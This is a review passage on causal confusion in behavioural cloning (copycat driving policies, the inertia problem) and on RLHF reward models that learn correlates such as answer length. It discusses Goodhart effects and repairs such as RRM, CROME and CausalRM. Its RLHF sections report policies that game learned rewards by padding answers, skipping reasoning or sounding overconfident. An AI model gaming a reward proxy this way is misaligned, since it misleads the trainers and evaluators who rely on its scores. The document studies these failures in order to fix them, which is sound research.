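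De Haan and colleagues had added the misleading input themselves, so they also reprinted driving results from *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames, with the game's navigation system as the expert. Every policy in the table below saw the road ahead and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead picture also showed the car's past path or a rough road map.

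| Added to the overhead picture | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Past path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Road map | 1.010 | 218.94 | 2.99 | 4.12 |

Perplexity measures how badly a policy predicts the expert's actions on held-out data, so lower is better. An intervention means that the game's own driver took over after the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. When the policy could see its past path, its perplexity was lower, but it drove only about half as far between interventions. Perplexity also fell when the overhead picture always had north at the top, while the distance between interventions dropped from 235.85 to 96.70.

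Adding the road map, which contained no record of past actions, also shortened the distance, so part of the harm may come from having any extra input. But the map shortened it much less and did not improve the predictions. Only the past path improved the predictions while making the driving much worse. Wang and colleagues blamed overfitting to the expert's data and did not test a causal explanation.

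### Finding the causes by experiment

Analysing the recordings may not be enough to identify the nuisance variables. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, where the input consists of two true causes and the previous action. They measured how much information each input gives about the expert's next action. Each gave between 0.38 and 0.71 bits by itself, but none added more than 0.03 bits once the previous state and action were known. Even the true causes add almost nothing, because the current state follows exactly from the previous state and action. A standard causal discovery algorithm would therefore conclude that none of the three inputs causes the action.

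They therefore used experiments, in two stages. The first stage trains one network to act as many policies. For n inputs, a list G of n ones and zeros says which inputs the policy may use:

π<sub>G</sub>(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G])

Here X ⊙ G sets the forbidden inputs to zero, and the network f also receives G. Training draws a new G at random each time, so the network learns to predict the expert's action from any subset of the inputs. MountainCar's three inputs have eight subsets, but 30 inputs have more than a billion.

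The second stage looks for the subset that contains only the true causes. De Haan and colleagues proposed two ways to do this.

In policy execution mode, the learner picks a subset of the inputs, runs the matching policy for one episode and records the total reward. A linear regression on all the episodes so far then gives each input a weight, which estimates how much using that input raises the reward. The learner picks the next subset G with probability proportional to exp(⟨w, G⟩), where w is the vector of weights, so it tries helpful inputs more often. The car crashes when its policy uses the brake light, so the light's weight falls. At the end, the learner keeps the inputs with positive weights. This method needs only one weight per input instead of a separate score for every subset, but it assumes that the inputs contribute independently to the reward.

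Expert query mode needs no reward. The learner runs a mixture of all its policies, finds the states where they disagree most, and asks the expert what to do there. For example, a policy that uses the light and one that ignores it will disagree when a pedestrian is ahead and the light is off. The learner then scores each subset by how well its policy matches the expert's answers.

DAgger, the most common remedy for distribution shift in imitation learning, also queries an expert. It runs the learner, records the expert's action for the states the learner reaches, adds these state-action pairs to the training data and retrains. DAgger needs enough expert answers to teach a policy how to act, while de Haan and colleagues need only enough to choose among existing policies.

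On both MountainCar and Hopper, the method beat DAgger with the same small number of queries. DAgger needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to reach similar rewards. Policy execution came close to the control policy's reward within tens of episodes and selected the right inputs in both tasks. Dropout, which hides inputs at random during training, helped less.

In the three Atari games, policy execution matched the control policy in Pong and UpNDown and improved on the confused policy in Enduro. Dropout helped only in UpNDown. Expert queries didn't work in any of the games, perhaps because a policy's agreement with the expert imperfectly predicts its reward.

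The method also needs disentangled inputs, meaning that no input mixes a cause with a nuisance variable. Pixels are not useful inputs of this kind, so for the Atari games de Haan and colleagues first trained a network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers that vary separately. This compression lowered the reward somewhat. To check whether disentangling matters, they mixed MountainCar's three inputs together with a random rotation. The reward fell from −137 to −145 with policy execution and from −140 to −165 with expert queries.

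Later researchers looked for causal information that was easier to obtain. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary only the state in which each demonstration starts. They hide a feature from the policy if no part of the starting state is statistically related to both that feature and the expert's actions soon afterwards. They prove that, under their assumptions, this never hides a true cause of the expert's actions. The method needs no rewards or further questions to the expert, but they tested it only on two simple control tasks.

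In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), the human teacher shows the robot which objects matter by putting markers on them and describing them in words. This is meant to keep a robot that is learning to pick up a cup from learning to reach beside a bowl that happened to be next to the cup. The bowl is a simpler correlate than the brake light because the robot's own actions did not put it there.

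### Cars that do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a failure of this kind without planting any misleading input. They trained policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, on recordings of an expert program. A car that has stopped at a red light nearly always stays stopped in the next frame, so the data strongly associate low speed with not accelerating. The cloned policies stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

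In one experiment, policies were trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving. The share of episodes that failed because the car stood still without using the throttle grew with the amount of data, and most of the best results came from policies trained on only 10 hours. The extra hours added a lot more ordinary driving but not enough new situations.

The policy needs the car's speed to decide whether to accelerate, so removing the speed reading would not solve this. Codevilla and colleagues instead trained the network to predict the speed from the camera image as a second task, which made it less dependent on the speed reading. In a new town and new weather, this raised the success rate from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. In regular traffic the rate rose only from 54 to 56 percent, and some cars still failed to restart.

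Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, attribute many such failures to copying the previous action. A policy can often infer that action from two successive frames, even when it isn't given the action directly. Suppose a recording shows a driver who waits at a red light and sets off when it turns green. A policy that repeats the previous action is right at every step except one, but when it controls the car, it keeps repeating its own waiting and never sets off. Wen and colleagues expect this problem when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and past actions are easy to recover from the history.

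One test for copying is to train a small network to predict a policy's next action from its previous nine. If the clone's actions are easier to predict than the expert's, the clone is probably repeating itself. The clone's actions were easier to predict for all six simulated robots tested. On Hopper, the prediction error for the clone was about an eighth of that for the expert. The more predictable a clone was relative to its expert, the lower its reward tended to be.

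Their remedy removes information about the previous action from the features the policy uses to choose its next action. One network turns the history into features, a second, adversarial network is trained to recover the previous action from them, and the first is trained to make this hard. The previous and next actions have a lot in common, so removing everything about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary is therefore also given the next action, so that the first network isn't rewarded for removing what the two actions share.

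On Hopper, the adversary increased the error in predicting the expert's next action about tenfold but raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Also limiting how much information the features could carry raised the reward to 1,086. DAgger reached 1,120 with 1,000 expert queries, and the expert reached 1,780. The method of de Haan and colleagues reached 145, probably because it could not disentangle the inputs.

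These experiments also show that history does not always hurt performance overall. In five of the six tasks, a clone that saw two frames earned more reward than a clone that saw one, even without the adversary. Copying usually removed only part of the extra frame's benefit. The adversary did not significantly improve performance in tasks with camera images.

### How much of the failure is causal?

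Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. The supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments is the previous state and action, and the learner could observe all the relevant variables. Spencer and colleagues argue that the distribution of the expert's actions A is therefore the same whether the inputs X are observed or set by intervention, P(A | X) = P(A | do(X)). A sufficiently flexible clone would then learn the expert's policy from unlimited data that covered every situation. They blame covariate shift, a change in how often each input occurs, caused here by the learner's own actions.

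In the brake-light example, P(brake | light on) and P(brake | do(light on)) differ when the light is the only input, but the full observation also includes the road. In ten of the 1,000 frames, the expert starts to brake while the light is still off, which shows that the expert is responding to the road rather than the light. These frames are rare, like the waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset, so they have little effect on the average loss.

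Spencer and colleagues then ask how quickly mistakes accumulate. Suppose a clone makes a mistake with probability ε in the expert's situations and must make T decisions. One mistake can lead it into a situation the expert never met, where it is likely to make another. In the worst case, its expected number of mistakes grows like T²ε, while DAgger can keep it to about Tε if the expert could easily recover from any single mistake. With 1,000 decisions and an error rate of one in 1,000, Tε is one mistake, but T²ε is 1,000, so the guarantee for cloning allows a mistake at every decision.

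They distinguish three regimes:

- In the easy regime, the clone's network can represent the expert's policy exactly, and enough data solves the problem.
- In the hard regime, it cannot, and the clone also reaches states that the expert never visits. Only further help from the expert can then prevent errors from multiplying in the worst case.
- In the "Goldilocks" regime, the network is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. No state is then more than C times as common for the clone as for the expert. A simulator can show where the clone goes, and training can give more weight to recordings of similar states. This restores errors that grow in proportion to T without any new questions to the expert.

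Spencer and colleagues ran plain behavioural cloning on seven standard control benchmarks, and it did well. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,605, compared with the expert's 4,487. On Ant, one of its weaker results, it scored 3,353, compared with the expert's 4,186. They also repeated experiments in which others, including de Haan and colleagues, had reported poor results for cloning, and got reasonable results with stronger optimisation and different networks. This weakens the evidence from simple benchmarks that cloning performs poorly, though Spencer and colleagues say those benchmarks are too easy to show the problems that occur in real driving.

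The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Covariate shift describes what changes when the clone replaces the expert, and the causal graph helps to predict which correlations will stop holding. Spencer and colleagues are right that a better network or better coverage may be enough when the policy can observe every relevant variable. Their suggestion that the problem is not causal is less convincing, because the shift they describe occurs only because actions affect later observations.

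Recent evidence also suggests that a shortage of data is not the whole explanation. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) trained policies in a robot simulator that supplies unlimited new demonstrations. Policies that chose one action at a time from the current state still almost always failed, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Giving a policy its history lowered its loss but could still harm its performance. Park and Levine consider both causal confusion and a more general distribution shift as explanations. Their result does not refute Spencer and colleagues, whose argument requires data that cover every situation. The simulated demonstrations were deliberately narrow, like human ones, so even an unlimited supply may never include the situations that a cloned policy's own actions lead to.

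### When the expert knows something the clone does not

Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden confounders are a separate problem. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a driver who hears a horn, which a clone with only cameras cannot detect. In the recordings, the driver brakes when the horn sounds and keeps braking while it continues. Recent braking is therefore good evidence of a horn, and the clone's best prediction is that the driver will keep braking.

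If the clone brakes by mistake, its braking is no evidence of a horn, but it responds as it would to the expert's braking and keeps braking. More recordings of the expert will not correct this, because the clone already predicts the expert correctly. The same problem arises in the hug-a-bear example, because the recorded hugs came from an agent that had looked at the bear first.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes hidden variables that the expert observes from those that the expert does not. In its airline pricing example, the people who set prices know about seasonal demand and outside events, which the data leave out. Operating costs also affect the recorded prices, but the people setting prices do not know these costs when they choose their profit margins. An imitator should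 try to infer seasonal demand, because the expert responds to it, but should not imitate the random effect of costs.

They write each recorded action as the expert's intended action plus noise:

a<sub>t</sub> = π<sub>E</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub>) + ε<sub>t</sub>

Here s<sub>t</sub> is the visible state, u<sub>t</sub> is what only the expert sees, and ε<sub>t</sub> is noise that nobody sees. The best policy available to an imitator, π<sub>h</sub>, gives the expert's average intended action for each history h<sub>t</sub>. Ordinary cloning learns π<sub>h</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) plus the average noise for that history. This average is not zero, because the noise also affects the states and the history therefore partly predicts it.

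Shao and colleagues remove it by assuming that the noise at one time is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The older history h<sub>t−k</sub> can then serve as an instrument, a variable that is related to the policy's input but not to the noise. Averaged over cases with the same older history, the noise is zero, so the right policy satisfies

E[a<sub>t</sub> − π<sub>h</sub>(h<sub>t</sub>) | h<sub>t−k</sub>] = 0

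The algorithm learns to generate recent histories and actions from older histories, then trains a policy on the generated examples. It did better than earlier causal methods in simulated tasks with both kinds of hidden variable. But the user needs to know k or an upper limit for it, and the older history predicts the present less well when k is larger. The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, which would not be true of a driver who sometimes brakes for a reason that isn't in the recording.

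### What recent policies do with history

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* that many designers of robot policies avoid the problem by leaving history out. But some tasks depend on what happened earlier. For example, a robot that must return a block to its starting place has to remember where the block was.

Torne and colleagues repeated the test for copying on newer policies. Policies that predict a single action by regression still depended on their previous actions more than the expert did. Diffusion policies, which refine random noise into a sequence of actions, had the opposite fault. Their actions were about 10 to 100 times less predictable from earlier actions than the expert's were.

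So Torne and colleagues did the opposite of Wen and colleagues. They trained the policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones, which forced it to keep information about the past actions. Together with changes to the training procedure, this roughly tripled the success rate of policies with long histories. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) found that predicting past actions did not always help, and that part of the benefit came from freezing the part of the network that processes images. A policy given its history therefore does not inevitably learn to copy its past actions, and a remedy for one kind of policy may harm another.

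Driving policies more often keep some history and limit its influence. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes two older approaches. ChauffeurNet takes the car's past motion as input but randomly drops it during training. PrimeNet feeds the predictions of a single-frame model into a model that takes several frames as input.

In *Not All History Helps*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a planner that keeps only its internal state from the previous planning cycle and learns how much to rely on it. Keeping one cycle led to fewer collisions and more accurate plans than keeping two or four. They argue that an old plan is most misleading when a car brakes, stops or restarts, which is also when a copycat policy makes its mistakes. Part of their evidence comes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, so the planner's decisions do not change the images it receives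 next. Tests on these recordings therefore cannot measure the full effect of feedback.

Tests on recorded drives can reward a planner for copying the car's past motion. *Driving on Memory* (2026) recounts how a planner with no view of the road achieved competitive scores on an earlier benchmark by using the car's own motion, its past path and a navigation command. NAVSIM, a newer benchmark, removes scenes in which continuing at constant speed is good enough, and scores each plan in a short simulation. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) instead gives planners the same past path with different destinations, so continuing that path can't be right for all of them.

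### Is this causal Goodhart?

The clone bases its decision on the brake light but does not act in order to turn it on. Behavioural cloning scores each action by how well it matches the expert's, not by what happens afterwards, so it does not train the clone to choose actions for the observations they produce. If the car had a switch that turned on the brake light without braking, and the expert never touched it, the clone would not learn to touch it either. Ashton's DQN dog, by contrast, pressed the barometer's button because it assigned value to the reading that followed.

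Even so, the clone's own actions break the correlation. "Keep braking" is nearly always right in frames where the expert's braking turned on the light, but it may well be wrong where the clone's braking did. Sampling frames from the expert's driving therefore removes the failure, as Garrabrant's test requires. The case also resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's shared cause intervention, because the clone now controls the previous action, which is part of the common cause.

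But on Garrabrant's narrower definition, the clone does not commit causal Goodhart, because nobody is using the light as a proxy for a goal or trying to turn it on. The clone wrongly conditions its actions on the light, and those actions then make the error harmful. Unlike a static classifier with a shortcut, which may never meet conditions in which the shortcut fails, the clone starts to create such conditions as soon as it takes control.

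The dog failed because it had no record of its last action, whereas having such a record makes the clone fail. The clone gets it either directly or through the brake light, and uses it to predict what the expert would do next. The effects differ because the dog learned from its own presses and what followed them, so a record of each press would have shown it that forced readings are worthless. The clone learned only from the expert's actions, and in those data repeating the last action almost always matched what the expert did next.

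## What happens when a policy optimises a reward model that has learned correlates?

Unlike the cloned driver, many language models get rewards for the results of their actions, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then train a policy using the model's score as the reward. Because good answers tend to be long, the reward model may learn to score long answers higher, which is conditioning on a correlate. A policy that pads its answers to raise the score is manipulating that correlate. The two errors occur in different networks, and padding raises the policy's reward only because the reward model favours length.

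### How length gets into the reward

The training data for a reward model usually consist of pairs: a prompt x, the answer y<sub>w</sub> that a person chose and the answer y<sub>l</sub> that they rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between the two rewards into a probability:

P(y<sub>w</sub> preferred to y<sub>l</sub> | x) = σ(r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−z</sup>)

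Equal rewards predict an even chance, and a difference of 2 predicts 88 percent. Training adjusts r to minimise the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ(r(x, y<sub>w</sub>) − r(x, y<sub>l</sub>))

Anything that helps a reward model predict which answer was chosen lowers its loss. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found in *RRM* that the chosen answer was longer in around 60 percent of their 700,000 training pairs. A reward model that could use only which answer was longer would minimise its loss by giving the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more reward. A real reward model can also use the content, but length is much easier to detect than accuracy.

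Liu and colleagues also show that it may be impossible to tell from the data whether length itself matters. If length and quality always rise together in the training pairs, a reward based on quality alone fits no better than one based partly on length, and adding more pairs of the same kind will not separate them. The two rewards differ only on answers that are long but not good, which a policy may start to produce once it is trained on the score.

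### Accurate comparisons, poor behaviour

In *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied the problem in three simulated robot tasks with a known true reward. In Reacher, an arm must bring its tip to a target; in Feeding, a robot must bring food on a spoon to a person's mouth; and in Itch Scratching, it must scratch a spot on a person's arm. Tien and colleagues mixed an expert's actions with random ones to get attempts of varying quality, and used the true reward to label the better attempt in each pair. They fitted a reward network to as many as 52,326 pairs, then trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

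| Task | Reward network's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning itself worked, since in each task the policy trained on the learned reward earned more of that reward than the policy trained on the true reward.

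The Reacher arm folded up and spun because the reward network had put a slight positive weight on angular velocity, which has no effect on the true reward. Through that weight, very fast spinning gave more learned reward than reaching the target. In Feeding, the network had learned the signed difference between the spoon and mouth positions instead of the distance between them. The two measures agree in front of the face, where all the successful attempts took place, but the signed difference keeps improving as the spoon moves past the mouth and behind the head.

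The more irrelevant inputs the Reacher reward network had, the worse its policy became. Mislabelled pairs also made policies worse, and adding more data with the same rate of noise made them worse still. When the Feeding reward network had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, although a policy trained on the true reward coped without that information. Larger reward networks did not reliably help. Accuracy on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of policy quality, since some networks with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5 percent.

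Itch Scratching failed even with perfect labels, full information and no irrelevant inputs. Performance improved a lot only when the network received an extra input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, so part of the problem was that the right rule was hard to learn.

Tien and colleagues call these failures causal confusion, but most of them look like extremal Goodhart under Garrabrant's test. An attempt that puts the spoon behind the person's head doesn't feed them, whether it was found by chance or produced by a trained policy.

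### Longer answers, and shorter ones

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers. They trained language models on three sets of preferences with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On WebGPT, a set of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words). They then compared rewards among answers within the same 20-token band of length. The average reward had risen by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so length explained about 98 percent of the gain. It explained about 73 percent on a set of dialogues and 47 percent on technical questions.

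The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. In a run that kept the policy closer to the original model, length explained 85 percent. The reward model had learned little from WebGPT besides length. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the training pairs by length, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, and guessing would score 50 percent.

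Answers also grow longer in newer models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average answer on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens under GRPO, another common reinforcement learning algorithm. A version of GRPO that rescales the reward to discourage needless length performed at least comparably with answers averaging 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require the extra text.

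The bias can also favour short answers. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used a network that predicts whether an answer to a maths problem will be correct as their reward. Long answers were more often wrong, but the network also gave longer answers lower scores when the problem and the outcome were the same (correlation −0.43). When they trained a policy on the raw score, it stopped reasoning.

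This is close to a pure case of causal Goodhart. When Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same problem, a correct attempt was shorter than an incorrect one about 58 percent of the time, so picking the shorter attempt would work slightly better than chance. But an answer that is short because the policy skipped the reasoning is no more likely to be right.

### Selecting long answers and writing them

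*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In its example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model learns to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting answers by the model's score then gives longer answers that are no better. Gao and colleagues expected this effect to look like regressional Goodhart in their data.

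Garrabrant's test gives a different result for this example, as a small model shows. Suppose that each answer's informativeness follows a standard normal distribution, that its quality equals its informativeness, and that its length equals its informativeness plus independent noise of the same variance. Measuring everything from the average,

E[quality | length = ℓ] = ℓ/2

E[quality | do(length = ℓ)] = 0

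Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from a fixed model and keeps the one with the highest score. If the score is length and n is 16, the chosen answer is on average 2.5 units longer than usual but only 1.25 units better, and this shortfall is regressional Goodhart. Padding an ordinary answer by 2.5 units does not improve it at all. Gao and colleagues' claim about selection is true only of padding.

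They are right that noise and padding would look similar in their data. In both cases the true score rises less than the reward model's score, so a graph of one score against the other does not show which is responsible.

In their experiments, a large reward model took the place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers and supplied the "gold" score, which stood for true quality. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised against them with either best-of-n or PPO. They measured how far each policy had moved from the original by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

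Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e<sup>α/β − 1</sup> and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the original model produces, while reinforcement learning can teach a policy to write padded ones. There are three problems with inferring from this that the difference between the curves measures the harm from padding.

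- **Distance is not the amount of optimisation.** For best-of-n, d² is log n − (n − 1)/n, so even 60,000 samples give a KL divergence of only about 10. Reinforcement learning covers far more distance for the same gain, and some of that movement may have nothing to do with the reward. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.
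- **Other Goodhart effects also shape the curves.** Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which affects both methods. Length is their example here too, since longer answers may be better within the range of the training data but not beyond it.
- **The gold score is itself a reward model's output.** If it also favours length, padding raises both scores and does not show up as a failure.

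Reinforcement learning can even amount to selection. RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model π<sub>ref</sub>. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the best policy under such a penalty, where λ is its strength:

π*(y | x) ∝ π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

If the reward depends only on length, the exponential factor is the same for all answers of a given length. The best policy then gives long answers more often, but they are the same long answers the original model would have given. Any further padding must come from training that does not reach this optimum or has no KL penalty, as in most of Gao and colleagues' runs.

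Singhal and colleagues' results show how much the penalty matters. They trained some policies with a reward for length alone, and had language models judge the answers against those of the original model. These are the results on WebGPT:

| Method | Average tokens | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with learned reward | 230 | 58% |
| PPO with length reward and penalty | 118 | 56% |
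| PPO with length reward, no penalty | 167 | 53% |
| Longest of eight original answers | 141 | 48% |

Training for length with the penalty did better than selecting for length, even though it produced shorter answers. If the policy had merely padded its answers, one would expect the opposite. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition, so the policy has to add description instead. Only some ways of lengthening an answer leave its quality unchanged.

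A better test for padding would be to have people compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's answers of the same length. If the trained policy's answers were worse, selection for length could not explain the difference.

### Causal repairs to the reward model

Several research groups have tried to keep correlates out of the reward model by changing how it is trained.

Liu and colleagues add pairs to the reward model's training data that contain answers to other prompts. If only one answer in a pair belongs to the prompt, it is labelled as preferred. If neither belongs, the pair is labelled a tie, even if one answer is longer or better formatted. This teaches the reward model not to reward length or formatting by themselves. The reward model could still ignore length in irrelevant answers but favour it in relevant ones.

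Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use counterfactual augmentation in a method called CROME. A language model lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse while changing as little else as possible. The original and the rewritten answer form a new training pair. CROME also pairs answers with unrelated questions and labels them as ties. For a tie between answers whose rewards differ by Δ, the loss is

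−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

which is smallest when Δ is zero.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the network instead of the data. Its reward model, CausalRM, splits the internal representation of an answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the reward from the causal part alone. An adversarial network is trained to predict the human preference from the non-causal part, while CausalRM is trained to make that prediction difficult. Another network must be able to reconstruct the full representation from both parts, so that neither is left empty.

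The objective does not clearly produce the split that these names suggest. If people chose the longer answer more often, length helps predict their choices, so adversarial training pushes information about length out of the non-causal part. The reconstruction requirement then favours keeping it in the causal part, which determines the reward. A separate penalty limits how much information the causal part can hold, and this may explain some of the method's success.

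| Method | Accuracy on preference pairs, standard to repaired | Test of the repaired reward |
|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench | Best of 8 and 64; DPO on one set of sampled answers |
| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | 81.2% to 87.8% on RewardBench | Best-of-n only |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | 83.0% to 85.6% on new maths sets; 59.7% to 62.3% on new dialogue sets | PPO, with true accuracy tracked during training |

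RewardBench is a collection of answer pairs that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The models in the table were trained on different data, so their scores are not directly comparable, but Srivastava and colleagues also trained a version of RRM on their own data, and it scored 82.5 percent. CROME improved mostly in safety and reasoning, whereas RRM lost about four points in reasoning.

The tests in the last column differ in how much they can show about causal Goodhart. In a best-of-n test, all the candidates come from a fixed model, so the test cannot show whether a policy would learn to pad its answers. CROME's good best-of-n results therefore show only that it selects well among the candidates it is given. With 32 candidates, a judge preferred CROME's choice in 45 percent of cases and the standard reward model's in 22 percent.

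Liu and colleagues went further by training a policy with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. They sampled five answers per prompt from the original model and used the reward model to pick the best and worst. Replacing the standard reward model with RRM cut the average answer from 2,416 to 1,723 characters and raised the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 33.5 to 52.5 percent. The policy could change its behaviour during training, but the reward model never scored the new kinds of answers the policy learned to write.

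Yang and colleagues ran the most demanding test, because their policies kept producing new answers and receiving rewards for them, and the correctness of the final answer to a maths problem does not depend on style. On problems like those in training, accuracy was 66.9 percent before PPO, 67.8 percent after PPO with a standard reward model and 74.0 percent after PPO with CausalRM. Predicted reward and true accuracy followed the same trend during training with CausalRM, but diverged to varying degrees with the other reward models.

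### What the repairs need to know in advance

Preference data alone do not show which attributes make an answer good, so a repair has to get this information elsewhere. A length penalty requires someone to identify length as the problem. CROME does not need a list of spurious attributes, but it relies on a language model to list the causal ones and change them one at a time. If that list includes thoroughness, for example, the improved answers will usually be longer too. Srivastava and colleagues use the tied pairs to counteract such side effects.

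RRM needs neither list, but it assumes that the unwanted attributes do not depend on the prompt. Length fits this assumption better than flattery does, because an answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion no longer flatters anyone under an unrelated prompt. A tie label there therefore does not train the reward model to ignore flattery.

Other methods need different information. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) corrects the scores of a model that judges steps of mathematical reasoning. People first have to label examples of wrong steps that received high scores. The method then finds the model's internal features that are unusually active on those steps, and averages the score over different values of those features. Song and colleagues used the corrected scores only to search among reasoning paths from a fixed model.

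In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how well a second network can reconstruct the prompt from the answer, and use this as a sign that the answer addresses the prompt. Their method raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2 to 86.8 percent, and they also tested it with best-of-n. But a proper refusal of a dangerous request can look off-topic by this measure, so they had to switch it off for some pairs.

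Penalising one correlate may also just lead the policy to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models tend to favour confident answers.

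Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer in the set. The same repaired reward model can succeed with one starting policy and fail with another. Benchmarks such as RewardBench therefore cannot show that a repair worked. Evaluators also need to measure the quality of the optimised policy's answers and check whether other attributes, such as confidence or flattery, have changed. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported all of this. They accept best-of-n sampling as one way to run the check, but detecting learned padding requires training a policy.

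It may be possible to make a correlate harder to exploit without removing it from the reward model. Li and colleagues corrected their reward model's scores for length, then converted them to a reward of 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. Once an answer passes the threshold, changing its length cannot increase its reward. Policies trained this way matched policies trained on verified answers, although the reward model had learned from about 560,000 verified attempts.

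*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a reward that learns to distinguish expert answers from the policy's own. When the reward was frozen, the policy's answers grew longer and moved away from the lengths experts use. Continually refitting the reward to the policy's latest answers suppressed this exploitation, even though length remained one of the reward's features. The policy trained with the refitted reward won 84.2 percent of direct comparisons.

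## How does invariant risk minimisation work, and what is its record?

The repairs to reward models required someone to know in advance something about what makes an answer good. Invariance methods instead require training data from several labelled environments, which are sources that differ in some conditions, such as hospitals, countries or years. A correlation that varies between environments is probably spurious, while one that holds in all of them is more likely to hold elsewhere. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies this idea to training neural networks.

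### Finding causes by comparing environments

IRM developed from invariant causal prediction, a statistical method for finding causes. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a property of causal models. If people intervene on any variables except the target Y, the distribution of Y given all its direct causes stays the same, because the mechanism that produces Y still works as before. The distribution of Y given one of its effects, or given only some of its causes, may change. In symbols,

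Y = g(X<sub>S*</sub>, ε)

Here S* is the set of direct causes and ε is noise independent of them. The function g and the noise distribution are the same in every environment, but the inputs X may have any distribution.

Peters and colleagues apply this reasoning in reverse. They test whether each subset of the inputs, including the empty set, predicts Y in the same way in every environment. In a linear model, that means the same regression coefficients and the same spread of errors. They report only the inputs that appear in every subset that passes.

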